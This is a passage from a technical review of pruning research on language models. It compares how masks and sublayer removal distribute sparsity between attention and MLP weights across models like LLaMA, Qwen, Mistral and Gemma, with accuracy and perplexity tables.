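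The equal rates may also come partly from LEAP's uniform starting mask. With the settings printed in the paper, the search would barely move at first. Each score starts at +3 or −3, and the formula initially multiplies it by 25 and divides it by 4, so the mask entries start at $\sigma(\pm 18.75)$. These values are within a hundred-millionth of 0 or 1, where the gradient nearly vanishes. But LEAP's masks are far better than Wanda's, so many scores must have changed sign, and the code probably uses smaller starting values than the paper gives.

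Mozaffari and colleagues inferred this claim from where the search ended. A run with forced equal rates would test it directly. A chart for their run with random starting scores would also help, because if blocks ended up equal from a random start, the pattern would be a property of the models.

### Which models LEAP's columns describe

The labelling problem in LEAP's Qwen results, noted earlier, probably extends to all four smaller models. Mozaffari and colleagues and Hourri and colleagues tested the unpruned models on six of the same question-answering tasks, and the scores match only when the labels are exchanged. These are the accuracies in percent:

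| Results from | Label | MMLU | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozaffari and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 24.95 | 74.81 | 71.93 | 35.41 | 58.72 | 28.80 |
| Hourri and colleagues | Gemma-3 1B | 24.95 | 75.03 | 71.84 | 34.90 | 58.64 | 28.60 |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | Gemma-3 1B | 36.92 | 74.27 | 65.53 | 31.31 | 60.30 | 26.20 |
| Hourri and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2 1B | 37.57 | 74.54 | 65.53 | 31.32 | 60.62 | 26.40 |
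| Mozaffari and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 47.36 | 69.97 | 64.18 | 29.18 | 55.80 | 24.40 |
| Hourri and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 47.71 | 70.24 | 64.48 | 29.52 | 56.20 | 24.20 |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2 1B | 54.13 | 76.55 | 74.28 | 42.75 | 69.38 | 30.60 |

Scores within each matched pair differ by at most 0.65 points. The last row has no counterpart in the PATCH results, and by elimination it should be LLaMA-3.2 3B.

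LEAP's own table also supports this. The model labelled LLaMA-3.2 1B beats the one labelled LLaMA-3.2 3B on all six tasks, which would be very odd for a smaller model from the same family. The problem is hard to see in the averages because the three other models all average between 48% and 49% when unpruned.

Perplexity is less clear because, with the labels exchanged, LEAP's unpruned values are 8% to 21% above PATCH's for all three models. The two studies may have measured it differently. The LLaMA-3.1 8B column seems sound because Mozaffari and colleagues calculated its unpruned accuracy from PATCH's published scores.

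The labels change the comparison with MaskLLM. Mozaffari and colleagues copied MaskLLM's results for the small models from the PATCH paper by model name, so if the labels are wrong, their table sets LEAP on one model beside MaskLLM on another. This is how the average accuracies at 50% sparsity compare:

| Model | MaskLLM | LEAP, labels as printed | LEAP, labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 40.91% | 44.93% | 44.53% |
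| Gemma-3 1B | 43.39% | 44.81% | 44.93% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 42.59% | 54.44% | 44.81% |

LEAP still wins on every model, but its most impressive gain, almost 12 points on LLaMA-3.2 1B, shrinks to 2.2.

The same confusion over labels makes the ablations hard to interpret. The paper calls the term that favours large weights the most important part of the method. Without that term, perplexity was worse than the full method's result in the column labelled Qwen, but better than its result in the column that seems to hold the real Qwen model.

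The finding about depth survives. The charts of all four models are nearly flat, so exchanging them would make no difference.

### Heads and neurons under separate budgets

*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains masks that remove whole attention heads and MLP neurons. Like GroupMask and LEAP, its method, DDP, keeps the pretrained weights frozen. LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA-2 7B, has 32 heads and 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 blocks, so the mask has only about 353,000 entries. Training the mask took about 40 minutes on 30 million tokens of web text.

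Each head or neuron has one trainable number $z$, which starts at 1 and multiplies the unit's output. If $z$ falls below zero, the multiplier is zero and the unit is gone. There is no random noise. A separate retention score measures how much of the budget the unit uses:

$$s = \text{clamp}\!\left(1.2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{2.4\,(z-\mu)}{\mu}\right) - 0.1,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clamp cuts off values below 0 and above 1. The score is 0 at $z = 0$ and reaches 1 at $z = 2\mu$, and $\mu$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 during training. A head with $z = 0.3$ counts as 0.23 of a kept head at the start of training and as a whole one by the end. Training therefore can't meet the budget by turning down many heads without removing any. Another term pushes the scores towards 0 or 1.

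After training, Huang and colleagues delete the units with a multiplier of zero and fold the other multipliers into the weights. The remaining heads can therefore grow stronger or weaker to make up for missing ones, which GroupMask and LEAP don't allow. At 20% sparsity on LLaMA-7B, widening the range of multipliers beyond 0 to 1 raised average accuracy from 61.7% to 63.9%.

The method cannot show whether attention or the MLP is more redundant, because it gives each its own budget with the same target. At 20% sparsity, attention loses about 20% of its heads and the MLP about 20% of its neurons, regardless of which is more redundant. The MLP accounts for 67% of the removed weights only because it holds 67% of the weights. The method also cannot compare redundancy among Q, K, V and O, because it masks whole heads.

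Putting all units in a single budget would not have fixed this, because a head in LLaMA-7B has about 171 times as many weights as a neuron, and a budget that counts units would count each as one. The budget would have to count weights, as GroupMask's does.

DDP can show how pruning in each sublayer is distributed across depth. In LLaMA-7B at 20% sparsity, head pruning was concentrated in a small subset of heads and blocks. At 50%, the remaining heads were distributed more unevenly. MLP pruning was heavier in the first blocks, lighter in the early and middle ones, and heavier again towards the end, with a slight drop in the last blocks. For dense models in general, Huang and colleagues report that pruning concentrates in later blocks. PATCH, by contrast, pruned the last blocks of its small models least.

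They also found that pruning rates varied more between blocks for attention than for the MLP, which they suggest points to greater redundancy in attention. The inference is weak. A block has only 32 heads, so removing 20% of all heads at random would give block rates with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for 11,008 neurons. Attention rates would therefore vary more even if both masks were random. An uneven spread shows which blocks can lose heads, but it doesn't show whether heads are easier to remove than neurons.

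Giving every block the same rate made little difference in DDP. At 20% sparsity on LLaMA-7B, it raised perplexity by 0.04 and lowered average accuracy by 0.48 points, while pruning itself had raised perplexity from 12.62 to 15.20. Equal rates hurt GroupMask far more, but its control was run at a much higher sparsity and also forced Q, K and the down projection to the same rate. DDP's attention and MLP rates were already equal, so its control only stopped rates from varying with depth. Together with LEAP's flat charts, these results suggest that depth matters little at moderate sparsity and that much of GroupMask's gain came from giving the matrices different rates. A GroupMask run with equal rates across blocks but free rates within each block would show whether this is right.

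The choice of heads and neurons did matter, and fine-tuning did not make up for a poor one. On LLaMA-2 7B at 20% sparsity, Huang and colleagues compared DDP with LoRAP, which uses a formula to choose neurons and low-rank approximation to compress attention. LoRAP scored 59.4% before fine-tuning and 63.0% after it, using 120 million tokens, while DDP reached 64.8% with 30 million tokens of mask training.

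Pruning larger units raised perplexity more. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 6.92 when Wanda pruned single weights, 8.30 with GroupMask's 1 × 256 groups, 9.37 with its 32 × 32 groups, and 10.34 when DDP pruned heads and neurons. The DDP figure comes from a comparison with another method, Týr-the-Pruner, and is on about the same scale as the others. Huang and colleagues report 26.34 for the same model and sparsity in their main results, but there the unpruned model has a perplexity of 12.18 instead of about 5. GroupMask also had an advantage over DDP because its masks were trained on text from the same collection as the test text.

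## Removing whole attention and MLP sublayers

In the coarsest pruning experiments, researchers delete a whole attention or MLP sublayer, let the residual connection carry the hidden state past it, and measure the loss in accuracy. Attention usually looks more redundant than the MLP in these experiments, which seems to contradict PATCH's masks. Much of the conflict comes from counting sublayers instead of weights.

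This line of work began with attention heads. In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig found that trained models could lose many of their heads at test time with little harm, and that some layers could work with only one. In the same year, Voita and colleagues trained gates over the heads of a translation model, an early form of learned mask. Removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues studied OPT-66B, a larger relative of OPT-125M, and found about 70% of its heads and about 20% of its MLP sublayers dispensable across 14 tasks. The MLP has two-thirds of the weights in an OPT block, so those heads make up about 23% of the block weights and those MLP sublayers about 13%.

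### Ranking sublayers by how little they change

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, deleted whole sublayers from five models. They ranked the sublayers by how much each one turns the hidden state. If $X$ is the hidden state that enters a sublayer and $Y$ is the hidden state after the sublayer has added its output, the importance score is

$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y)$$

If the hidden state has length 10 and the sublayer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the score is 0.005. If the added vector has length 5, the score is 0.106. A vector that points in the same direction as the hidden state scores zero, whatever its length. He et al. computed the scores once on a small amount of text and deleted the lowest-scoring sublayers in one step, without retraining. Deep sublayers had the lowest scores, except for the last few.

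Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B each lost less than one point of average accuracy when He and colleagues removed 8 of their 32 attention sublayers. The loss was also under one point for Llama-2 13B without 8 of its 40 attention sublayers, and for Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B without 32 of their 80. The models differed more when they removed half of the attention sublayers. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points in Llama-3 70B, 2.4 in Llama-2 70B and 3.3 in Llama-2 13B, but by 12.2 in Llama-3 8B.

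Two other studies report similar limits. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don’t Need All of It* removed a third of the attention sublayers from Llama-2 13B and found a 0.9% drop in average performance. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) ranked sublayers by a different score, removed 12 of Llama-3.1 8B's 32 attention sublayers, and kept over 95% of the model's performance.

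Removing MLP sublayers lowered scores much more than removing attention sublayers. Mistral 7B lost 3.4 points without 4 MLP sublayers and 16.9 points without 8, compared with 0.5 points without 8 attention sublayers. Removing attention also saved more time. Mistral ran 1.23 times as fast without 8 attention sublayers and 1.06 times as fast without 8 MLP sublayers. Removing an attention sublayer also frees the memory that its stored keys and values would take up.

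He and colleagues also ranked all the attention and MLP sublayers together by score and removed the lowest-scoring ones first. This procedure removed only attention sublayers until more than 14 were gone in Mistral and more than 18 in Llama-2 13B, then began removing MLP sublayers too. It is a kind of global budget, measured in sublayers rather than weights.

### Counting weights instead of sublayers

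In Llama-2 13B, an MLP sublayer has about twice as many weights as an attention sublayer. In Mistral 7B, whose matrices have the same sizes as LLaMA-3.1 8B's, it has 4.2 times as many, and in Llama-2 70B 4.7 times as many. The matrix sizes turn the accuracy results of He and colleagues into a comparison by weight:

| Model | Sublayers removed | Share of all block weights | Change in average accuracy |
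|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 8 attention | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| | 4 MLP | 6.7% | −1.3 |
| | 16 attention | 13.2% | −2.1 |
| | 8 MLP | 13.4% | −6.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 attention | 7.2% | −3.0 |
| | 4 MLP | 10.1% | −3.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 32 attention | 7.1% | −0.1 |
| | 8 MLP | 8.2% | −1.4 |
| | 48 attention | 10.6% | −7.0 |
| | 16 MLP | 16.5% | −8.0 |

In Llama-2 13B, removing attention sublayers lowers accuracy at most a third as much as removing the same number of weights from MLP sublayers. In Llama-2 70B, attention is also the better place to cut for the first 32 sublayers. This advantage is gone by 48 attention sublayers, since removing 16 MLP sublayers instead lowers accuracy by only one more point and removes over 50% more weights. In Mistral, removing MLP sublayers lowers accuracy slightly less per weight even at the smallest cuts that do comparable damage.

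Grouped-query attention explains part of this, because it makes attention sublayers smaller, so a model can lose many of them before the total number of weights removed becomes large. Llama-2 13B is the only one of the five models with full multi-head attention.

*ElastiFormer* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2B deteriorated faster when it skipped MLP sublayers than when it lost attention heads. This comparison also depends on the unit removed. An MLP sublayer has many times the weights of an attention head, so the result is no evidence about redundancy per weight.

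The loss in performance from removing MLP sublayers also depends on which ones are removed. He and colleagues removed four from Mistral, and its MMLU score fell by only 0.8 points. In a 2024 study, Siddiqui and colleagues removed four from the same model, and its score fell from over 60% to below 30%. The two studies presumably chose different sublayers.

### Why attention adds so little

Attention scored lower than the MLP throughout the training of MAP-Neo-7B, whose developers published intermediate checkpoints. The 2026 journal version of the paper, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, adds that the redundancy is already present in randomly initialised models. According to He and colleagues, it comes from sparse attention patterns, overly similar token representations, and the small size of attention's outputs.

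Low scores in untrained models weaken the link between a low score and redundancy. No sublayer in an untrained model is useful, so a low score there must come from the architecture. Attention averages value vectors over many tokens, and averages of unrelated vectors are short. The score therefore partly measures the size of a sublayer's output rather than its usefulness. This doesn't affect the accuracy results, which come from deleting the sublayers and testing the model.

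*Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* proposes instead that some deep attention sublayers learn during training to suppress their own output, so that the MLP and the residual stream carry the representation. Its method ranks sublayers by how strongly their queries and keys are coupled, using only the weights. This fits GroupMask's heavy cuts to Q and K in the deep blocks of LLaMA-2 7B. The two explanations are compatible, since training could widen a difference that the architecture creates.

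### What accuracy misses

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, repeated the removal of attention sublayers with the same ranking. They removed up to 16 sublayers, one at a time, from five models and tested them on eight datasets. These are the changes on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in percentage points:

| Model | Attention sublayers | 8 removed | 12 removed | 16 removed |
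|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | −2.1 | −4.8 | −14.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | −0.9 | −3.4 | −25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | −1.1 | −4.8 | −21.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 36 | −5.6 | −20.3 | −25.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 36 | −7.0 | −17.0 | −26.3 |

The loss is small at first and then steep, and it starts earlier in the Qwen models. Sixteen of Mistral's attention sublayers hold 9.6% of the block weights, slightly less than the four MLP sublayers that He and colleagues removed. Removing the attention sublayers did more damage on all four datasets that both studies used. Accuracy on BoolQ, for example, fell by 33.5 points, compared with 3.4 points for the MLP cut. The two studies prompted the models differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

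Accuracy on sentiment datasets was much less stable. Removing one attention sublayer from Llama-2 7B raised its accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews, by 15.7 points. On the same dataset, Qwen-3 4B lost 12.8 points with 8 sublayers removed, 3.3 with 12 removed and 34.1 with 16 removed. The labels in these tasks are often a single token, and Tropeano and colleagues suggest that longer answers give more stable results because they average out the noise from pruning.

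They then asked whether explanations of the model's answers stay faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relied on. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two standard explanation methods, alter the input and use the resulting changes in the output to estimate how much each input token contributed to an answer. Tropeano and colleagues tested the resulting token rankings in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the model's confidence when they delete the top 10% to 50% of tokens, so a faithful ranking scores high. Sufficiency is the average drop when they keep only those tokens, so a faithful ranking scores low.

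Removing attention sublayers can sharply reduce comprehensiveness while barely changing accuracy. With 8 removed, Llama-2 7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell by 1.3 points, but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.282 to 0.112. The effect varies by model and task, since Mistral's comprehensiveness on ARC-Easy rose slightly after the same cut, from 0.266 to 0.280. Comprehensiveness also falls when a model becomes less confident in general, so a lower score may reflect lower confidence rather than a worse explanation, as Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge.

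Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also tended to get worse in Mistral and Llama. In the Qwen models it improved on the sentiment tasks, possibly because confidence and accuracy fell together. The study left out MLP removal because it damages accuracy too quickly. Its results therefore show that attention sublayers affect behavior that accuracy doesn't measure, but not whether MLP sublayers affect it more.

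*Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that attention matters more in models that turn a whole text into one vector for search than in models that generate text.

### Pruning attention and the MLP at equal rates

Le, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Pruning*, compared the two halves of the block at equal pruning rates, using attention heads and MLP neurons as units. Their method is dynamic. For each batch of text, it runs a small sample of the tokens through part of a block and uses the result to decide which heads or neurons to skip. They pruned either only the heads or only the MLP of LLaMA-2 7B, whose unpruned perplexity in their tests was 6.0 and whose average accuracy was 64.0%:

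| Pruning rate | Part pruned | Share of all weights removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Attention | 7% | 6.8 | 63.7% |
| | MLP | 13% | 7.2 | 62.6% |
| 40% | Attention | 14% | 10.0 | 59.1% |
| | MLP | 25% | 10.1 | 59.2% |
| 60% | Attention | 21% | 33.5 | 49.0% |
| | MLP | 39% | 21.1 | 52.5% |

Attention was slightly easier to prune than the MLP at a 20% pruning rate, about equal at 40% and clearly harder at 60%. Per weight, attention was more fragile at every rate. Removing one percentage point of the model's weights from attention raised log perplexity about 1.3 times as much as removing one from the MLP at the 20% rate, 1.8 times at 40% and 2.5 times at 60%.

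Attention heads are fragile even though whole attention sublayers are easy to drop, mainly because the cuts fall in different places. He and colleagues deleted deep attention sublayers and left the early ones whole. Le and colleagues kept only the first three blocks whole and pruned the other 29 equally, so removing 60% of heads on average meant removing 66% from each of those 29 blocks. This cut into early and middle blocks, where attention scores as important. Removing 40% of attention lowered accuracy by 2.1 points when He and colleagues took whole sublayers from Llama-2 13B, and by 4.9 points when Le and colleagues took heads from LLaMA-2 7B. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is consistent with this explanation.

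The size of the cut matters too. He and colleagues got their reassuring results for models of 7 to 13 billion weights by removing 20% to 40% of the attention sublayers, and Llama-3 8B broke down at 50%. Both studies found that attention tolerates light cuts and then fails quickly, though it tolerates larger cuts when the method can choose which blocks to cut.

The published code for FLAP, an earlier method that scores heads and neurons, accidentally squares the scores of attention heads but not those of neurons, which shifts pruning towards the MLP. Le and colleagues ran it with and without the squaring at the same overall pruning rates. At 40% on LLaMA-2 7B, squaring lowered the pruning rate of attention from 35.4% to 17.6% and the perplexity from 38.9 to 29.1. It also helped on LLaMA-2 13B at 40% and on the 7B model at 20%. On the 13B model at 20%, however, it left attention unpruned and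 perplexity rose from 7.5 to 7.7. At a fixed overall rate, pruning less of the attention therefore usually helped, though leaving it all in place could hurt.

The result does not hold for every model. Using their own score and masks fixed in advance at a 40% rate, Le and colleagues found attention more fragile than the MLP in LLaMA-2 7B, with a perplexity of 15.4 when attention was masked and 10.9 when the MLP was. In OPT-13B the order was reversed, with a perplexity of 12.9 for attention and 25.1 for the MLP. In each model, two other scoring rules produced the same order as theirs.

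### Heads that attend to the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why deep attention is so often dispensable. Because the attention coefficients must sum to one, a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put them somewhere. Many heads put most of the total on the first token, usually a special marker that opens every text and carries no meaning. Researchers call such a head a sink head. Its sink score is the average coefficient that the tokens of a text give to the first token:

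$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_{t,0}$$

Here $\alpha_{t,0}$ is the coefficient that token $t$ gives to the first token, and $T$ is the length of the text.

These models block attention to later tokens, so the opening marker can attend only to itself, and its value vector in any given block is the same for every text. A head with a score near 1 attends almost entirely to this marker and therefore adds almost the same vector to every token of every text. Deleting the head removes almost no information about the text, but the model may still rely on the constant vector, and Sok and colleagues put nothing in its place.

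They first removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B and tested each model on MMLU. Removing a head with a high sink score changed accuracy little. Removing heads with low scores had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy noticeably. Sink scores were highest in the deep blocks, where removing a head also hurt accuracy least on average. Llama-3.1 8B was a partial exception, because removing some of its early heads hurt accuracy even though they had high scores.

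Testing heads one at a time cannot rule out duplication, but Sok and colleagues also removed many high-scoring heads at once. These are the results with 12.5% of the heads removed:

| Model | Version | Multiple-choice average | WikiText-2 perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Unpruned | 64.8% | 10.21 | 39.2% |
| | Sink heads removed | 64.1% | 11.27 | 26.3% |
| | Heads chosen by Wanda | 59.4% | 13.53 | 2.4% |
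| Llama-3.1 8B | Unpruned | 67.3% | 7.71 | 49.1% |
| | Sink heads removed | 66.9% | 11.25 | 44.5% |
| | Heads chosen by Wanda | 64.7% | 8.50 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Unpruned | 64.9% | 17.31 | 86.1% |
| | Sink heads removed | 64.3% | 19.87 | 31.7% |
| | Heads chosen by Wanda | 61.8% | 18.49 | 18.8% |

The Wanda version sums Wanda's scores over a whole head. The sink score beat it on both accuracy measures in all three models, although the Wanda version gave lower perplexity in two of them. Removing the sink heads hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy, but Qwen3-4B lost 54 points on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that require it to write out several steps. Multiple-choice questions therefore don't measure everything these heads contribute.

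The overlap figures suggest that the removed heads came evenly from all depths. In Gemma-3-4B, which has eight heads per block, the average overlap between any two methods' choices is an exact multiple of 1/32. That would follow if each method removed one head from each of the 32 blocks between the first and the last. If so, the experiment separates the effect of the sink score from the effect of depth. It shows that the score is a good way to choose which heads to remove within a block, but not that deep heads are more dispensable than early ones.

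Sok and colleagues deleted whole blocks, choosing them by their average sink score. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-4B, this kept more multiple-choice accuracy than any other ranking they tried, including ShortGPT, which ranks blocks by how little they change the hidden state, much as He and colleagues rank sublayers. In Llama-3.1 8B with a quarter of the blocks removed, deleting the last blocks worked better, with an average accuracy of 42.6% against 39.0% for sink scores. However, every method raised that model's perplexity above 1,000, so the comparison is between badly damaged models.

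All of these models use grouped-query attention and the standard softmax. Some proposed designs add a constant to the softmax denominator, which lets a head attend to nothing. Heads in such a model wouldn't have to put their unused attention on the first token, and Sok and colleagues note that their score might then fail to rank the heads at all.

They also compared deleting only attention sublayers with deleting whole blocks, removing about the same number of weights each way. In Gemma-3-4B, 23 of the 34 attention sublayers hold about as many weights as 4 whole blocks. Deleting the 23 attention sublayers raised perplexity from 10.21 to about 2.5 million and lowered average accuracy to 33.1%, close to guessing. Deleting the 4 blocks raised perplexity to 20.02 and left accuracy at 58.9%. Attention holds so few of this model's weights that removing this many means deleting sublayers the model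 needs as well as the dispensable deep ones.

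## Whether the pattern holds across random seeds, data and tasks

PATCH's masks spared attention in the small models, while GroupMask's mask cut it heavily in LLaMA-2 7B. The difference may come from the models, but the split of pruning between attention and the MLP could also change within a single model. Repeated training runs remove nearly the same share of each matrix, though the particular weights removed vary more. Changing the task affects the split much more, and can reverse whether attention or the MLP looks more redundant.

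### Four seeds on the same weights

Mask training uses random noise, which the seed determines. Hourri and colleagues trained PATCH masks for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and LLaMA-3.2 1B with four seeds at each sparsity. The exact tiles that stayed whole varied somewhat between seeds, but the allocation of pruning was stable. The middle blocks lost the most weights and the last blocks the fewest. In LLaMA, K and V stayed dense in every run, and most of the removed weights came from Q and the MLP matrices.

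Some of this agreement is automatic, because the MLP is so large in these models that its pruning rate can hardly change at 45% sparsity. The result for K and V is more informative, since training could have pruned either of them by up to half. Their pruning rates probably come from training rather than the starting mask, because each run starts from a SparseGPT mask that appears to give every layer the same sparsity.

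Hourri and colleagues don't report how many tiles the runs agree on. High agreement would mean little at 45% sparsity, because two unrelated masks that each make 90% of the tiles sparse would agree on 82% of them by chance.

The seeds also give a noise level for judging earlier comparisons, such as the one with the rule that applies MaskLLM's 2:4 masks only to the MLP:

| Model | Weights removed by PATCH | Perplexity over four seeds | MLP-only rule (weights removed) |
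|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 45% | 14.49–14.61 | 14.54 (44%) |
| | 35% | 13.84–13.89 | 13.92 (35%) |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 45% | 12.23–12.55 | 12.13 (41%) |
| | 35% | 11.56–11.86 | 11.39 (34%) |

At the 35% target, the rule also leaves the last few blocks dense. On Qwen at 45%, the rule's perplexity falls within the range of the PATCH seeds, so the two methods are tied on that measure. On LLaMA, the rule beat all four PATCH runs, although it removed slightly fewer weights. Free allocation, by contrast, lowered Qwen's perplexity by 0.48 to 0.64 compared with equal rates. That gain is at least about four times the largest spread between seeds, so seed variation does not explain it.

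All the runs for a model prune the same pretrained weights, so they show only that the allocation doesn't depend much on noise in mask training. A second Qwen-2.5 0.5B, pretrained from different random weights, might have a different allocation.

### A different training text

Hourri and colleagues also trained the masks on C4 instead of SlimPajama. WikiText2 perplexity rose by 0.34 to 0.87, more than it had varied across seeds, while average accuracy changed by less than half a point. They conclude that the allocation is stable across corpora. However, they report only perplexity and accuracy for C4, and two quite different allocations could give similar scores.

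MaskLLM's masks depend on the text used to train them. Training them on C4 raised perplexity by 1.05 on Qwen and 1.30 on LLaMA. MaskLLM prunes 50% of the weights everywhere, so the whole increase comes from choosing different weights within the groups of four. Some of PATCH's increase probably has the same cause.

C4 is also a weak test, since SlimPajama contains C4 text, along with Wikipedia, books and code. Masks trained only on code or only on Korean text would better test whether the allocation is a property of the model rather than of the data.

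### Masks that adapt a model to images

In a vision-language model, an encoder turns an image into vectors, a small projector maps them to the hidden size of a language model, and the language model answers questions about the image. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted such models by training masks over the frozen weights of the projector and language model. Each weight has a score $S$, and its mask value is $\sigma(S/T)$ with a fixed temperature $T$. The loss is the error on the answers, with no budget term. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, every mask value starts at about 0.95.

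These masks remove very few weights. The best binary mask for Qwen removed only 0.05% of them, and the model scored 59.1% on GQA, a set of questions about images, compared with 57.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing 0.1% lowered the score to 53.0%. The language model can spare far more weights on text tasks, where Wanda removed a quarter of them and lowered performance by only 0.3 points. The mask was trained to improve performance on a new task, so it mainly removes weights that interfere with that task.

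Zhang and colleagues compared masks over single weights with masks over whole attention heads and MLP neurons, using five seeds for each. The weight masks had similar scores and overall sparsity across runs but suppressed different weights. The head and neuron masks were much more repeatable. Every run strongly suppressed head 7 of the first block and left most other heads active. Each run also suppressed about 400 MLP neurons, mostly in the middle blocks, especially blocks 10 to 12.

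One reason for the difference is that changing a single weight has a tiny effect on the loss, which noise in training can easily hide. A neuron in this model has 2,688 weights that act together, so it gives a stronger training signal. There are also far fewer heads and neurons to choose from. The more repeatable masks performed worse, scoring 43.7% on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, against 49.6% for the weight masks. Zhang and colleagues had tuned the training settings only for the weight masks, so better settings might narrow that gap.

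The 400 neurons are about 0.3% of the model's 116,736, and one head is about 0.3% of its 336, so by this measure neither attention nor the MLP is more redundant than the other. The neurons' depth matches PATCH's result, since PATCH also pruned the middle layers of this model hardest, though it used a different objective and different data.

Zhang and colleagues also masked only attention or only the MLP in four vision-language models, each tested on six tasks. The MLP masks scored higher in 19 of the 24 comparisons, often by less than a point. In Qwen, the MLP masks had about seven times as many entries to adjust as the attention masks, which may explain the difference in scores.

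### When many masks work equally well

Suppose pruning any one of ten tiles would do the same small amount of damage, and the budget requires pruning five. There are then 252 equally good masks, so two runs will probably prune different tiles, though both prune half of them. In that case, the pruning rate is a property of the model, while the choice of tiles depends on the run.

Two runs may prune different tiles because the tiles are unimportant, or because they are duplicates and noise decides which copy survives. Researchers could tell these cases apart by pruning every tile that either run pruned. The damage should grow roughly in proportion to the number of tiles removed if they are merely unimportant, but much faster if they are duplicates, because the larger cut removes both copies.

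In either case, a single mask is poor evidence that a particular weight is useless. It is better evidence about a whole matrix, provided other runs mask a similar fraction of its weights. Evidence about one unit, such as head 7, is strongest when every run suppresses it. LEAP's run from random starting scores could have tested this further if its model labels were reliable.

### One mask for every task

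PATCH trains its masks on general text, so the same allocation has to serve every task. On LLaMA-2 7B, the damage varied enormously between tasks. The last column of this table gives the fraction of the model's lead over random guessing that it lost:

| Task | What it tests | Unpruned | 45% removed | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic and professional knowledge | 41.82% | 27.28% | 86% |
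| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 43.52% | 35.84% | 41% |
| HellaSwag | picking a sensible continuation | 57.13% | 51.61% | 17% |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 78.07% | 75.41% | 9% |
| RACE | reading comprehension | 39.52% | 38.76% | 5% |

Guessing gives about 25% on all of these except PIQA, where it gives 50%. The pruned model is therefore barely better than chance on MMLU. With only 25% of the weights removed, it scored 32.33% on MMLU, and its lead over guessing was less than half the original model's.

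In RACE the answer is in the passage, while MMLU mostly requires facts stored in the model's weights. Rare facts affect few tokens of ordinary text, so training a mask on average prediction error does little to preserve them. This may explain the gap, although Hourri and colleagues did not test it.

Free allocation didn't protect MMLU in LLaMA-2 7B, since MaskLLM scored slightly higher than PATCH (27.65% for MaskLLM) with half the weights removed. It did help on LLaMA-3.1 8B, where PATCH scored 47.32% at 45% sparsity and MaskLLM scored 42.47%. We can't tell from these results whether attention or the MLP holds the lost knowledge, because PATCH has to prune both heavily in LLaMA-2 7B at 45% sparsity. Hourri and colleagues suggest training separate allocations for particular tasks, which would show whether knowledge questions need different matrices from reading questions.

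### Turning a text into one vector

Search systems often use a dense retriever, which turns each query and document into a single vector and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. E5-Mistral is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for this purpose. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* reports the effects of removing whole sublayers from E5-Mistral and other models. The researchers ranked the sublayers by He and colleagues' score, computed on 256 samples of C4.

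The table gives nDCG@10, which rates the top ten search results on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over 13 datasets. After pruning, the researchers trained every model for retrieval except E5-Mistral, which received no further training.

| Model | Unpruned | 8 attention removed | 8 MLP removed | 16 attention removed | 16 MLP removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral | 59.1 | 54.3 | 57.2 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
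| Mistral 7B | 56.1 | 53.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 55.5 | 53.4 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 54.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 54.8 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 52.9 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 42.3 | 50.6 |

Removing 16 attention sublayers made E5-Mistral useless for search, while removing 16 MLP sublayers lowered its score by more than half. Eight MLP sublayers hold 4.2 times as many weights as eight attention sublayers, but removing the MLP sublayers did less than half the damage, so removing attention did about ten times as much damage per weight.

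Attention sublayers mattered more than MLP sublayers when E5-Mistral was used for search, but the order was reversed when Mistral 7B generated text. The sublayers removed were probably similar in both cases, because the score ranked the two models' MLP sublayers in much the same order and rated the later attention and MLP sublayers as most dispensable. A ranking computed on general text therefore did not predict that attention would matter so much more for search.

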